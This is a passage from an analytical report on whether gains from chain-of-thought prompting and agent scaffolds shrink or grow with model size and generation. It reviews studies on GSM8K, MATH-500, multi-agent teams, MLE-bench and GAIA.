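Much more changes between model generations. The newer model may have better data, a different design and more post-training, and it need not be larger. SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science* reports that OpenAI used the same base model, GPT-4o, for o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series, and that post-training and more reinforcement learning alone drove 18 months of gains. If so, a graph of how much a prompt or scaffold helped each of these models would not show the effect of base model size. Epoch AI observes that capabilities rose over a year in which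 training compute grew little, and suspects that better data was the cause.

Newer models may also have trained on examples of the enhancement in use. The web now contains many worked solutions written by AI models and transcripts of agents using tools, and developers can deliberately produce more. An enhancement could therefore help large and small models of one generation equally, yet help every model of the next generation less.

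The third comparison gives the same model a larger inference budget. Davidson and colleagues describe a test of AlphaCode, a programming model, in which a version with 300 million parameters and a million attempts per problem outperformed one with 9 billion parameters and a thousand attempts. They estimate that the thousandfold increase in attempts improved performance as much as using more than 100 times the training compute would have. The test doesn't show whether extra attempts help larger models more.

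The effects of budget and model size are easy to confuse because larger models cost more to run. A model with ten times as many parameters can make only about a tenth as many attempts of the same length on the same computing budget. An enhancement based on repeated attempts could therefore give the larger model the same gain per attempt but a smaller gain per dollar. Researchers have to state whether they are comparing models at an equal number of attempts or an equal budget.

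### Absorption

The difference between size and generation matters most when a gain seems to disappear. In absorption, a later model does by default what an earlier one did only with an enhancement, so the measured gain shrinks but the capability remains.

Suppose an older model scores 50% unaided and 67% with an enhancement. Its successor scores 67% both ways because the developer trained it to work as if it had the enhancement. The gain has fallen from 17 points to zero, even though the successor performs as well as the enhanced older model. A different successor might score 50% both ways, perhaps because it ignores the instructions on which the enhancement depends. Its gain is also zero, but it no longer reaches 67%. A table that lists only gains can't distinguish between these cases, so a useful study has to report both the plain and the enhanced scores.

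Absorption also looks much like benchmark saturation. An enhancement that moves a model from 99% to 99.5% doubles its odds of success, just as it did for weaker models, but the half-point gain may make it seem that the model no longer needs the enhancement. If the enhancement again doubles the odds on a harder benchmark, adding about 0.7 to the log-odds, the model has not absorbed it.

When an enhancement becomes part of a newer model's default behavior, it may still require extra compute. For example, if a newer model reasons at length without a special prompt, comparing its default score with an older model's makes the improvement seem to require no extra compute, when part of it comes from using more compute during inference.

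The gain from a single enhancement may follow several patterns in turn as models grow. Below a certain size, the enhancement may not work because the model isn't capable enough to use it. Davidson and colleagues mention that small versions of Toolformer struggled to learn to use tools. Above that size, the gain may grow as larger models apply the enhancement more skilfully, and then hold steady. If the developer later builds the enhancement into training, the measured gain disappears. Anyone who compares only two models could see only the rise or the fall and mistake it for the general pattern.

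### What a clean experiment would hold fixed

Davidson and colleagues recommend using one model family, trained compute-optimally, with benchmarks chosen in advance. The models should come in at least three sizes, since two points can't show whether a trend is curved, and should preferably span at least a hundredfold range of compute. The inference budget, whether measured in attempts or computation, should be the same for every model, and researchers should test more than one budget if they can.

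The enhancement also has to be tested fairly at every model size. Wen and colleagues found that the best settings for one optimizer could be poor for another, that many claimed speedups shrank against a well-tuned baseline, and that the ranking of two optimizers could reverse before the end of training. Prompts and scaffolds presumably have similar problems. A scaffold developed on a large model may work poorly with a small one, so a gain that seems to grow with size may reflect only how well the scaffold suits each model.

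A benchmark has to be hard enough that the best model can still improve and easy enough that the worst model solves some problems. Its difficulty also affects how many problems it needs. In the invented example, with a 50% baseline, about 70 problems are enough for the 17-point gain to be twice its standard error, treating the two scores as independent. With a 99% baseline, the same compute-equivalent gain needs about 2,400 problems to meet that standard.

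*Pretraining progress is mostly data*, an article on Dwarkesh Patel's site, describes a pretraining experiment that comes close to the right design. It trains a model on every combination of seven training recipes and seven collections of text from 2019 to 2025, with the same compute and the same way of splitting text into tokens. Its curves of score against compute use five compute budgets and at least three runs with different random starting points. At the largest budget, better data reduced the compute needed by a factor of 12.0, and better recipes reduced it by a factor of 3.7. But that budget was only 10^19 calculations, and the article warns that data quality may matter less for larger models and that some recipes may show their value only at larger scale.

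The equivalent grid for post-training would test models of several sizes from each of several generations, with and without the enhancement. It would need older and newer models with roughly equal training compute, so that a change between generations could not be mistaken for an effect of size. It would also need the base models, because a released chat model may already include the enhancement, and testing on that model would measure only the remaining gain.

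## Prompting gains in larger and in newer models

Prompting is one of the easiest enhancements to compare across models because each can be given the same text. In basic few-shot prompting, the examples contain only questions and final answers. Chain-of-thought prompting gets the model to write out its reasoning before answering, either by including the working in the examples or just by adding a phrase such as "Let's think step by step". Writing out the steps helps because a model does a roughly fixed amount of calculation for each token and can build on what it has already written.

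Researchers disagree about which models benefit most from prompting. *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought* (Ariel, Hadad and colleagues, 2026) collects more than twenty published claims about prompting and related techniques. Some studies found the largest gains in large models, and others in small or old ones. Part of the disagreement reflects real differences between generations of models, but a good part comes from differences in what the researchers compared each technique with.

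### The early finding that large models gained most

Jason Wei and colleagues introduced chain-of-thought prompting in 2022. They reported that it helped only models with about 100 billion parameters and made most models below 10 billion worse. Two other teams soon reported that the gain grew with model size, one of them using only the phrase "step by step".

Wei's team tested PaLM at 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters, and Davidson and colleagues converted the results into compute-equivalent gains. On GSM8K, Cobbe and colleagues' set of grade-school math problems, chain-of-thought prompting improved the 62-billion-parameter model more than scaling up to 540 billion parameters did. All the PaLM models were trained on the same amount of text, so the compute-equivalent gain is about 540/62, or 9.

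That figure is for a single model size, so it can't show a trend. It is probably also too high, because the largest PaLM was trained on only about 1.4 tokens per parameter, compared with about 13 for the middle one. The lower estimates that Davidson and colleagues obtained from newer models support this.

Small models usually gain little, but there were exceptions. On a task of joining letters from several words, chain-of-thought prompting improved the 8-billion-parameter PaLM by more than 67, a larger gain than came from increasing the model's size to 540 billion parameters.

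Few-shot prompting similarly did little for small GPT-3 models, while larger ones could pick up a task from solved examples. But the gain depended heavily on the benchmark. For the 6.7-billion-parameter version, it was more than 26 on SuperGLUE but only about 2 on two question-answering benchmarks.

### Predicting the gain in large models from small ones

Three sizes of PaLM are too few to fit a reliable curve. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, instead used 77 public base models from 21 families. Families differ in how efficiently they turn compute into ability, so the team needed a common scale. They found that three combinations of standard benchmark scores explained about 97% of the differences between models. They then expressed each model's ability as the compute that a model from Meta's Llama 2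 family would need to match it.

On this scale, they fitted one S-shaped curve to GSM8K scores without chain-of-thought, using examples that gave only answers, and another to scores with eight worked examples. They did the same for BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult tasks in logic and language. The table shows what their published equations imply for two Llama 2 models, with compute in units of 10^21 calculations. The last column is the compute-equivalent gain, which is the extra compute a model would need to reach the same score without the technique. The BIG-Bench Hard scores are adjusted for guessing.

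| Benchmark | Llama 2 model | Without chain-of-thought | With chain-of-thought | Points gained | Extra compute needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 7 billion parameters | 6% | 17% | 10 | 10 times |
| GSM8K | 70 billion parameters | 17% | 61% | 44 | 71 times |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 7 billion parameters | 8% | 13% | 5 | 2.6 times |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 70 billion parameters | 23% | 43% | 19 | 5.1 times |

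On both benchmarks, the gain grows with capability, whether measured in points or in compute. The enhanced curve is 1.9 times as steep as the plain one on GSM8K and 1.3 times as steep on BIG-Bench Hard. The 71-fold gain is uncertain because it relies on extrapolating to a plain model with about ten times as much compute as any in the original study, while the 5.1-fold gain is within the range of models that existed.

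The GSM8K curves with and without chain-of-thought cross at about one-thirteenth of the smaller Llama 2 model's compute. Below that point, chain-of-thought would make models worse, which fits the 2022 reports that it harmed small models. This matters little in practice because both curves are at about 2% there.

To test whether small models predict large ones, Ruan and colleagues fitted the curves only to the 47 models trained with no more compute than the smaller Llama 2 model. The curves predicted the scores of 30 stronger models well, both with and without the technique. Predictions from parameter counts or training compute alone were less reliable on GSM8K. The method therefore works best once a large model exists and someone has run the standard benchmarks on it, and is less useful for forecasting a model that nobody has trained yet.

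The team also published its equations and checked them four months later against models released in the meantime. The forecasts were reasonable overall, but the one for scores without chain-of-thought was "a bit off". An error in that forecast affects the estimated gain, which is the difference between the curves with and without chain-of-thought.

The gain from self-consistency, which takes a majority vote over several chains of thought, grew more slowly with model size. According to the same equations, it added about 1 point to chain-of-thought at the smaller Llama 2 size and 5 points at the larger.

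A model can rank higher on the common capability scale because it is larger or because it is newer and better trained, so the rising gain can't be attributed to size alone.

### Later reports of shrinking gains

From 2025, however, several studies found that some prompting methods do little for reasoning models or make them worse. Meincke, Mollick and colleagues reported in *Prompting Science Report 2* (2025) that chain-of-thought prompting helps models without built-in reasoning, especially older or smaller ones, but makes a negligible difference to models trained to reason. They asked each question 25 times, according to the summary by Ariel and colleagues. DeepSeek reported that few-shot prompting, which adds solved examples to the prompt, consistently made its reasoning model R1 perform worse.

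Khan (2025), in *You Don't Need Prompt Engineering Anymore*, compared three prompts on GSM8K across three OpenAI models. The first was the question alone, and the second added a request to think step by step. The third called the model a "pure mathematical reasoning engine" and forbade it to use common sense or any information outside the problem.

| Model | Problems | Bare question | Step by step | Constrained |
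|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 100 | 86% | 91% | 93% |
| GPT-4o | 100 | 88% | 93% | 97% |
| GPT-5 | 1,317 | 94.0% | 96.4% | 94.0% |

The constrained prompt scored best on GPT-4o, but on GPT-5 it did no better than the bare question. According to Khan, the prompt's rules stopped GPT-4o from making unwarranted assumptions but made GPT-5 read ordinary language too literally. For example, one problem described a phone as "two times older" than a one-year-old phone, and under the rules GPT-5 calculated its age as three years instead of two.

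The evidence for this reversal is weak. The constrained prompt's lead on GPT-4o comes from four problems in a single run, and even if all four differences favoured it, chance would produce a split that uneven about one time in eight. The GPT-5 result uses enough problems to be convincing on its own, but it is unclear which model Khan tested, because the identifier given for it dates from October 2024, about ten months before OpenAI released GPT-5.

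In Khan's data, whether the simple step-by-step prompt helped GPT-5 less than older models depends on the unit. The prompt multiplied the odds of a correct answer by a similar factor on each model: 1.6 on GPT-4o-mini, 1.8 on GPT-4o and 1.7 on GPT-5. By this measure its effect did not decline, and its gain in percentage points fell from 5 on the two older models to 2.4 on GPT-5 only because scores were approaching 100%.

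*Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve* (Pushkin, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives stronger evidence that some models no longer need the prompt. The team tested three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on GSM8K: Mathstral, which is specialised for mathematics, and the general-purpose models Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1. They took the worked examples from the benchmark's training problems and averaged each result over ten random selections.

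| Model | Problem alone | "Let's think step by step" | Best score with worked examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathstral | 83.8% | 86.1% | 74.2% |
| Qwen2.5 | 88.6% | 90.9% | 87.6% |
| Llama 3.1 | 67.3% | 81.4% | 80.3% |

Worked examples lowered Mathstral's score by almost 10 points and Qwen2.5's by about 1 point, but raised Llama 3.1's by 13. The team suggests that examples written by people distract a model that already reasons well in its own style. Mathstral's other results support this, since it scored up to 83.6% when the examples were its own solutions, almost the same as with no examples.

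Saturation doesn't explain this pattern. The step-by-step phrase doubled Llama 3.1's odds of success but raised Mathstral's by only about 20%. Mathstral also scored higher without the phrase than Llama 3.1 did with it, as one would expect if its specialised training had already taught it to reason step by step. But all three models are about the same size and date from 2024, so the comparison is about training and can't show what happens as models grow.

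The study also shows that a model's score can depend heavily on how its answers are extracted. With one worked example, Qwen2.5 scored 3.0% when a program looked for the answer in the benchmark's format, and 86.9% on the same solutions when the researchers asked the model to restate its answer as a number. Adding more examples raised the format-based score to 81.1%, which a reader could easily mistake for a large gain in reasoning.

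### Reasoning in the baseline

A more basic problem with most of these studies is that the baseline may already include chain-of-thought. The gain is the score with written reasoning minus the score with a direct answer, but many models write out their reasoning even when not asked to. Ariel and colleagues found that 16 of 20 published comparisons had no safeguard against this.

They measured the effect with two baselines. For the requested baseline, they asked the model for only the final answer. For the forced baseline, they also wrote the start of the answer into the model's reply and let the model add at most 16 more tokens, which left no room for reasoning. In one example, a model was asked for only the answer to a division problem, but it explained how to divide fractions and used 84 tokens. When forced to answer within the limit, the same model got the problem wrong.

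The main panel had 29 open-weight models of up to 35 billion parameters, from the Gemma, Llama, Mistral, Phi and Qwen families. Each model answered questions from GSM8K and the competition mathematics benchmark MATH-500, and all but one also answered questions from BIG-Bench Hard. The team switched off any built-in reasoning mode and averaged each gain over 24 randomly drawn prompt templates, because small changes in format can change a score.

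Despite the instruction, the models exceeded 16 tokens in 43% of requested answers on each mathematics benchmark and 32% on BIG-Bench Hard. On GSM8K, the rate for individual models ranged from 0% to 100%. Because length is an imperfect sign of reasoning, a language model also labeled a sample of 2,525 answers by whether they contained a reasoning step, and two people checked some of the labels. Among answers over 16 tokens, it found a reasoning step in about two-thirds of those on the mathematics benchmarks and 44% of those on BIG-Bench Hard. It found one in at most 1% of the shorter answers.

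The wording of the request strongly affected how much the models reasoned. When given no instruction about showing their working, every model answered at length on GSM8K. When told not to show it "under any circumstances", they still did so a third of the time. Accuracy in the requested baseline rose and fell with the amount of reasoning, while average forced accuracy stayed between 22.8% and 25.1% under all six wordings.

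The problem extends to very capable models. The most accurate model in the study was Qwen4-Max, a commercial model from Alibaba, which the team ran with its reasoning mode off. On 398 MATH-500 problems, chain-of-thought prompting gained only 2.7 points over requested answers (95% interval 1.5 to 3.9), but 16.0 points over forced answers (12.5 to 19.5). When asked for the answer alone, the model had still written long answers to 79% of the problems. If those answers were as good as chain-of-thought answers, only the other 21% would leave room for improvement, and 21% of 16.0 is 3.4 points, close to the 2.7 measured.

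Models differ in how often they reason unprompted, so the choice of baseline also changes which ones seem to benefit most. Switching baselines reversed the order of about one in five pairs of models. It also changed how the gain relates to capability. The next table shows how many more points a model gained from chain-of-thought for each extra point of accuracy in its direct answers.

| Benchmark | Requested baseline | Forced baseline |
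|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | −0.32 | 0.34 |
| MATH-500 | 0.03 | 1.07 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 0.33 | 0.82 |

On MATH-500, a model whose forced answers were 10 points more accurate than another's typically gained almost 11 points more from reasoning, but this difference nearly disappears with requested answers. On GSM8K, the two slopes are too uncertain to establish the direction of either trend, but they clearly differ. When the team ranked models by Epoch AI's general capability index, the gain rose with capability under both baselines on all three benchmarks, though less steeply with requested answers. Requested baselines therefore understate the stronger models' advantage, which would explain some of the conflict between the 2022 studies and later ones such as the report by Meincke and colleagues.

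Few-shot prompting is affected too. On GSM8K, five examples showing only questions and answers lowered accuracy by 5.7 points in the requested baseline but raised it by 2.9 points in the forced one. The examples led the models to answer briefly, and the share of long answers fell from 44% to 4%. The apparent harm came largely from the models no longer reasoning unprompted.

The team proposed correcting the forced gain by multiplying it by the share of requested answers that stay short, as in the calculation for Qwen4-Max. This reduced the number of model pairs in the wrong order from 84 to 24 out of 406 on MATH-500, and from 83 to 48 on GSM8K.

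The correction failed on HotpotQA, a benchmark of questions that combine facts from several Wikipedia passages. The team held this benchmark back until the other analyses were finished and wrote down predictions before the final check. They expected long answers to explain at least half of the variation in baselines between models, but the actual share was about 2%. Many correct answers on HotpotQA are long names, so length is a poor sign of reasoning. Raising the limit to 64 tokens didn't help, because it caught only 13% of the answers that contained reasoning. Chain-of-thought also added only a median of 0.7 points, so small differences were enough to change the order of models. The correction is best kept to tasks with short answers and substantial gains from reasoning.

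Forced answers also have a weakness, since starting a model's reply for it can change more than the amount of reasoning. One Qwen model rarely wrote out any reasoning on MATH-500, yet it scored 36% with requested answers and 51% with forced ones. A requested baseline is better for deciding whether to add a prompt to a product, but a forced baseline comes closer to measuring how much written reasoning contributes, which is more relevant to whether the gain persists.

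### Size, generation and absorption

When the baselines are separated, the effect of size looks much less regular than it did in 2022. Ariel and colleagues retested the old claim in eight series of models, each from one developer and one generation. The gain over forced answers rose with size in all eight series on BIG-Bench Hard, but in only four on MATH-500 and three on GSM8K. Chain-of-thought rarely made the smallest model in a series worse.

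They also ran six further models, including two from the Mistral 3 release with 8.9 billion and 675 billion parameters.

| Benchmark | Parameters | Forced answer | With chain-of-thought | Points gained | Odds of success multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 8.9 billion | 24.3% | 94.4% | 70 | 53 |
| GSM8K | 675 billion | 56.2% | 96.8% | 41 | 24 |
| MATH-500 | 8.9 billion | 22.1% | 81.5% | 59 | 16 |
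| MATH-500 | 675 billion | 43.9% | 90.4% | 47 | 12 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 8.9 billion | 48.5% | 82.3% | 34 | 4.9 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 675 billion | 62.7% | 88.3% | 26 | 4.5 |

The larger model gains fewer points on all three benchmarks, mainly because it answers more questions correctly without reasoning and so has less room to improve. Measured in odds, the gain shrinks much less on MATH-500 and BIG-Bench Hard, and it remains large on all three benchmarks. The comparison is weak evidence about size alone because the models also differ in design, with the larger one activating only 41 billion of its parameters for each token. But it does show that written reasoning can still greatly improve the accuracy of a model with hundreds of billions of parameters.

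The contrast with Llama 2 suggests that the effect of model size on prompting gains depends on the model generation. In Ruan and colleagues' curves, chain-of-thought raises a Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters from 6% to 17% on GSM8K. The Mistral model of similar size goes from 24% to 94%. The prompts differed, and only the Mistral model had received post-training, but these differences seem unlikely to explain the whole gap. In the older generation, large models gained most because small ones reasoned badly. Once developers had trained small models to reason well, size mattered less on these benchmarks.

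Newer models have therefore gained more from written reasoning in at least some cases, but the prompt that asks for it now adds less because the models have absorbed the technique. On the 100 MATH-500 problems that every model answered, Qwen4-Max scored 83.9% when forced to answer at once, 95.5% when asked for only the answer and 98.9% with a chain-of-thought prompt. It made 11.6 points of the 15.0-point gain without that prompt.

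These studies don't settle how the gain will change in future models, because none of them varied size and generation separately while holding training compute equal. The gain is also getting harder to measure, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer let users switch off reasoning in their current flagship models. Researchers who want a baseline without reasoning have to force short answers, and they can do that only where the developer lets them write the start of the model's reply.

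## Agent scaffolds and stronger models

Newer models get much of the benefit of step-by-step prompts without needing them, and the same could happen with scaffolds. A scaffold may get a model to plan, keep notes for it, or make it check its answer. If a stronger model does these things without the scaffold, the scaffold will add less. But a stronger model may also follow longer plans, use tools more skilfully and notice more of its own mistakes, in which case the same scaffold would add more.

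Both expectations have supporters. In *Humanize MLE Agents* (2026), Li, Zhang and colleagues cite Anthropic's advice to remove instructions for checks that newer models perform on their own. In *Just a Wrapper?* (2026), a separate study from the one on LSTMs and Transformers, Gundlach, Brown and colleagues consider whether future models will simply design tools as they need them, but think it more likely that scaffolds will stay important or become more so.

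### How a scaffold works

A language model only produces text, so a scaffold has to turn that text into actions. A common simple design is ReAct, short for reasoning and acting.

1. The scaffold gives the model the task and a description of the available tools.
2. The model writes some reasoning and a request to use a tool, such as a web search.
3. The scaffold runs the tool.
4. It adds the request and the result to the history and sends the history back to the model.
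5. Steps 2 to 4 repeat until the model submits an answer or runs out of budget.

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, write the loop as three equations, which in words are:

action = model(history)

observation = environment(action)

new history = history + action + observation

If the history becomes longer than the model can read at once, the scaffold cuts part of it. In one example, from a test based on Minecraft, the agent has to make a wall. In three turns of the loop, it looks up the recipe, moves six blocks of stone onto the crafting grid and crafts the wall.

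More elaborate scaffolds divide the work into roles. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) tested a planner-actor-rater design. The planner reads the question and writes a short list of steps, without using tools or attempting an answer. The actor follows the list, uses the tools and submits an answer. The rater then judges whether the answer is correct and in the right format. If not, it gives a reason, the planner revises the list and the actor tries again.

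The same model plays all three roles under different prompts, so the design adds no knowledge. It can still help if the model is better at recognising a wrong answer than at avoiding one, but each extra role requires more computation. Triframe, a scaffold from the testing organisation METR, goes further by dividing the work in a similar way before every action. An advisor suggests a strategy, several actors propose actions, several raters compare the proposals, and the scaffold carries out only the highest-rated one.

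Most studies compare an elaborate scaffold with a simple one, so they measure the gain from the extra structure but not the gain from having a scaffold at all.

### Adding agents, and the 45% threshold

The best-known evidence for shrinking gains concerns scaffolds that run several agents at once. Kim and colleagues tested 260 combinations of model, benchmark and architecture, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. They compared a single agent with four kinds of team. In a centralised team, an orchestrator divides the task among other agents and combines their findings. In a decentralised team, the agents debate, and a hybrid team does both. In an independent team, the agents work separately and the scaffold joins their outputs.

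The table shows average scores across models, with some of the lowest team scores calculated from the percentage changes in the paper.

| Benchmark | Single agent | Best kind of team | Worst kind of team |
|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp-Plus (web research) | 32% | 35% | 21% |
| Terminal-Bench (command line) | 34% | 35% | 28% |
| Finance-Agent (financial analysis) | 35% | 63% | 55% |
| SWE-bench Verified (bug fixing) | 52% | 51% | 44% |
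| PlanCraft (Minecraft crafting) | 57% | 35% | 17% |
| Workbench (office tasks) | 63% | 66% | 56% |

Kim and colleagues summarise the pattern as capability saturation: adding agents stops helping once a single agent scores above about 45%. The threshold comes from a regression that predicts a system's score from 19 variables and combinations of variables. In their calculation, the effect of adding agents is

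A × (0.040 − 0.236 × P)

where A increases with the number of agents and P is the single agent's score, measured in standard deviations from the average. The expression is zero when P is 0.040/0.236, or 0.17, which they convert to a score of about 45%. Below that score, adding agents should help, and above it, adding agents should hurt.

The exact threshold is uncertain. The 95% interval for the 0.040 estimate runs from −0.074 to 0.155, which would put the threshold anywhere from 0.31 standard deviations below the average to 0.66 above it, even if the 0.236 were exactly right. The calculation also leaves out other terms that change when agents are added, such as coordination overhead. The full regression was a better practical guide, picking the best architecture for 87% of held-out configurations, compared with 20% for random choice.

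The table also suggests that the type of task matters more than the single agent's score. Finance-Agent accounts for nearly all the benefit when the single agent scores below 45%, and PlanCraft for most of the harm when it scores above that. Financial analysis divides naturally, since one agent can read company filings while another reads the news. A PlanCraft task such as making a wall is harder to divide. In one example, a centralised team assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check an inventory that every agent could already see, and only the third agent's work was necessary. The models would presumably have had the same trouble with PlanCraft even if the single agent had scored 35%.

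Yang and Shi (2026), in *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?*, published their plan in advance and tested the rule on customer service for an airline, a shop and a telephone company, with a language model playing the customer. The multi-agent team had an orchestrator that talked to the customer, an agent that used the database and an advisor on company policy. It did worse than a single agent in 12 of the 13 combinations of model and domain that passed their basic checks, and about equally well in the other. In two of the 13, the single agent scored clearly below 45%, so the rule predicted that a team would help, but the team scored 13 and 22 points lower. A better-designed team might have done better, since the results were partly due to the orchestrator not seeing the descriptions of the database tools and the database agent carrying out only about a quarter of the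 orchestrator's requests for changes exactly as written.

Yang and Shi also point out a statistical problem with any claim that gains shrink as the baseline rises. If a single agent does well on a test partly by luck, its baseline is too high, and the gain from adding agents (the team's score minus the baseline) is too low by the same amount. So even if the true gain is the same for every model, a graph of gain against baseline will slope downwards. If chance accounts for a quarter of the variance in baselines, the slope will be −0.25.

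Two of Kim and colleagues' six benchmarks used only 20 tasks each, so a score near 50% has a standard error of about 11 points. Their regression predicts scores instead of gains, but the single agent's score is a predictor and apparently also one of the outcomes, so a similar bias may have contributed to the threshold. According to Yang and Shi, the 0.236 term loses statistical significance once Kim and colleagues correct for similarities between related configurations.

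To avoid this problem, Yang and Shi measured each model's capability by its single-agent scores in the other two domains. The slope of the gain against capability was then −0.41, with a 95% interval from −1.51 to 0.68. The data are compatible with a gain that falls steeply as capability rises, stays the same, or increases.

Extra computation also complicates comparisons between teams of agents and single agents. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026) argues in *PACE* that researchers should credit a team with a gain only if the single agent had at least as much of the relevant resources. In one study that the paper re-examines, a single answer was right 67% of the time and a debate among five agents was right 71.5% of the time. A simple majority vote over the five agents' first answers was right 74.7% of the time and used less computation than the debate, so the debate's gain over a single answer doesn't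 show that debating helped.

Kim and colleagues gave single agents and teams the same maximum number of iterations, which doesn't guarantee equal use of other resources. Yang and Shi report that centralised teams took an average of 27.7 turns, compared with 7.2 for single agents. A team that loses despite taking more turns is good evidence against adding agents, but some of the large gain on Finance-Agent may come from the extra work. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi uses only 18 of Kim and colleagues' comparisons, all on SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench. The centralised team beat the single agent in 5 of them and scored 4.2 points lower on average. This is a reason to doubt that teams help on those two benchmarks, but 18 comparisons are weak evidence about the 45% threshold.

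### Elaborate scaffolds against simple ones

Claude Code and Codex are the scaffolds that Anthropic and OpenAI sell to programmers. In February 2026, METR reported a test of whether these products outperform its own simpler, general-purpose scaffolds. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes about half the time, where length is how long a human expert needs.

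METR compared the time horizons of Claude Code and ReAct on Claude Opus 4.5, and of Codex and Triframe on GPT-5. When it resampled the results many times to estimate the uncertainty, Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples and Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%, so neither difference was statistically significant. Claude Code still seemed to be improving when it reached its token limit, but when METR quadrupled the limit to 32 million tokens, the time horizon barely changed.

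This is reasonable evidence that elaborate software added little for those two models on those tasks. It isn't evidence that the gain has shrunk, because METR had also seen no major improvement in an early test of Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 3.7, a much weaker model. Triframe isn't especially simple either. Preliminary results suggested that GPT-5 did better with Triframe than with ReAct and that Opus 4.5 did worse.

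Li and colleagues compared a weaker and a stronger DeepSeek model on 16 tasks from MLE-bench, in which an agent enters past machine-learning competitions from the website Kaggle and tries to score well enough for a medal. They ran both DeepSeek models in the company's own scaffold and in three that other researchers had built for this kind of work. The table shows the share of tasks on which the agent earned a medal.

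| Scaffold | Time limit | DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Preview (weaker) | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash (stronger) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's own | 6 hours | 16.7% | 77.1% |
| ScienceFlow | 24 hours | 25.0% | 68.8% |
| MLEvolve | 12 hours | 18.8% | 50.0% |
| ML-Master 2.0 | 24 hours | 6.3% | 37.5% |

Two of the three custom scaffolds beat DeepSeek's own on the weaker model, but none did on the stronger one, even though they had two to four times as much time. Li and colleagues call this "harness staleness" ("harness" is another word for scaffold).

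With 16 tasks, some of these differences are tiny. ScienceFlow won 4 medals with the weaker model, compared with an average of 2.7 over three runs for DeepSeek's scaffold, and 11 with the stronger model, compared with 12.3. It therefore went from only about 1.3 medals ahead to about 1.3 behind. MLEvolve's drop, from 0.3 medals ahead to 4.3 behind, is more convincing. ML-Master 2.0 had no advantage to lose because it was already behind with the weaker model.

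Li and colleagues then tried the custom scaffolds on four OpenAI models, from GPT-5.5 to GPT-6.1-sol, giving each scaffold six hours. All three scored lower than Codex on all four models, but their deficits didn't grow steadily with newer models. MLEvolve, for example, trailed Codex by 6, 69, 25 and 50 points, from the earliest model version to the latest. The six-hour limit may also have lowered the scores of custom scaffolds designed for 12 or 24 hours.

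The same paper contains evidence that a different kind of scaffold still helps strong models. In long sessions, the models' responses were 30% to 45% shorter in hours three to five than in the first two hours, and later experiments brought smaller improvements. Li and colleagues therefore wrote a scaffold that ends each session after at most five experiments and starts a new one with an empty history, but keeps the code and results. Across all 75 MLE-bench tasks, Claude Opus 5's medal rate was 72.4% with Claude Code alone and 76.0% with these restarts, though the 76.0% comes from a single run. Alternating sessions between Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-sol raised the rate to 78.2%, but some of that gain comes from adding another capable model.

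### A failed prediction on GAIA

Starace expected stronger models to be less sensitive to the choice of scaffold and registered this prediction before collecting data. The test used GAIA, a benchmark of questions that require web research, reading files and several steps of reasoning. Five models made three attempts at each of 53 Level 1 questions and 86 harder Level 2 questions. Starace tested ReAct, the planner-actor-rater design and a planner-then-executor scaffold, in which the model writes one plan without using tools and then carries it out.

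The table shows accuracy at Level 2. Where there are two figures, the first counts every attempt, and the second leaves out attempts affected by a software defect.

| Model | ReAct | Planner-actor-rater | Planner-then-executor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31.4% | 42.6% / 50.7% | 22.5% / 24.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52.3% | 62.0% / 74.4% | 59.7% / 71.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55.8% | 69.8% / 83.7% | 65.5% / 82.4% |
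| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 69.4% | 75.2% | 86.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 76.4% | 77.9% | 82.2% |

Without the affected attempts, the difference between the best and worst scaffold for Opus, the most capable of the three Claude models, was 28 points. That was the largest difference in the experiment, and the prediction failed. Planner-actor-rater multiplied Opus's odds of success by 4.1 relative to ReAct, compared with 2.7 for Sonnet and 2.2 for Haiku, so the ceiling effects described earlier don't explain the result. Planner-actor-rater's advantage was small and statistically uncertain for Gemini and GPT-5.5, so it may depend more on model family than on capability.

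Measured the same way, the Level 1 results fit the prediction. The gap between the best and worst scaffold was 25 points for Haiku, 13 for Sonnet and 3 for Opus. Starace offers two explanations for the change at Level 2. A poor scaffold may waste more of a strong model's ability on hard tasks, or Opus may have had more room to improve there.

The defect makes the size of the effect uncertain. When a Claude model tried to fetch a web page, Anthropic's interface sometimes returned an error code that the software couldn't handle, and the attempt ended. This happened 314 times, all in the two planning scaffolds. Counting these attempts as wrong unfairly penalizes those scaffolds and reduces the difference for Opus from 28 points to 14. A third analysis, limited to questions that every combination of model and scaffold completed at least once, also gave a difference of 14 points.

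But excluding the affected attempts may overstate accuracy, because the error tended to occur in runs long enough for the software to have shortened the history, and those questions were probably harder than average. If half of Opus's 43 affected attempts with planner-actor-rater had succeeded, its accuracy would have been 78%, and the difference from ReAct would have been about 22 points.

A more serious problem is that the scaffolds had different tools. ReAct had a web browser that the model operated step by step, while the other two had a web search tool and a text editor. The difference between ReAct and the others therefore reflects both the scaffold's structure and its tools. Only the two planning scaffolds had identical tools. At Level 2, the difference between them was 20 points for Haiku and 4 for Opus, or 26 and 1 without the affected attempts. It was 4 points for GPT-5.5 and 11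 for Gemini. With equal tools, Haiku, the weakest model, was the most sensitive to the choice of scaffold, much as Starace had predicted. This comparison can't show how much either scaffold would add to a simple loop with the same tools, but it makes the evidence against the prediction much weaker.

Starace also switched off the models' built-in reasoning to control costs, although the original plan was to leave it on. A planner may help more when the model isn't already planning in its own reasoning, so the gains could be smaller in normal use.

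### Costs, and training a model with its scaffold

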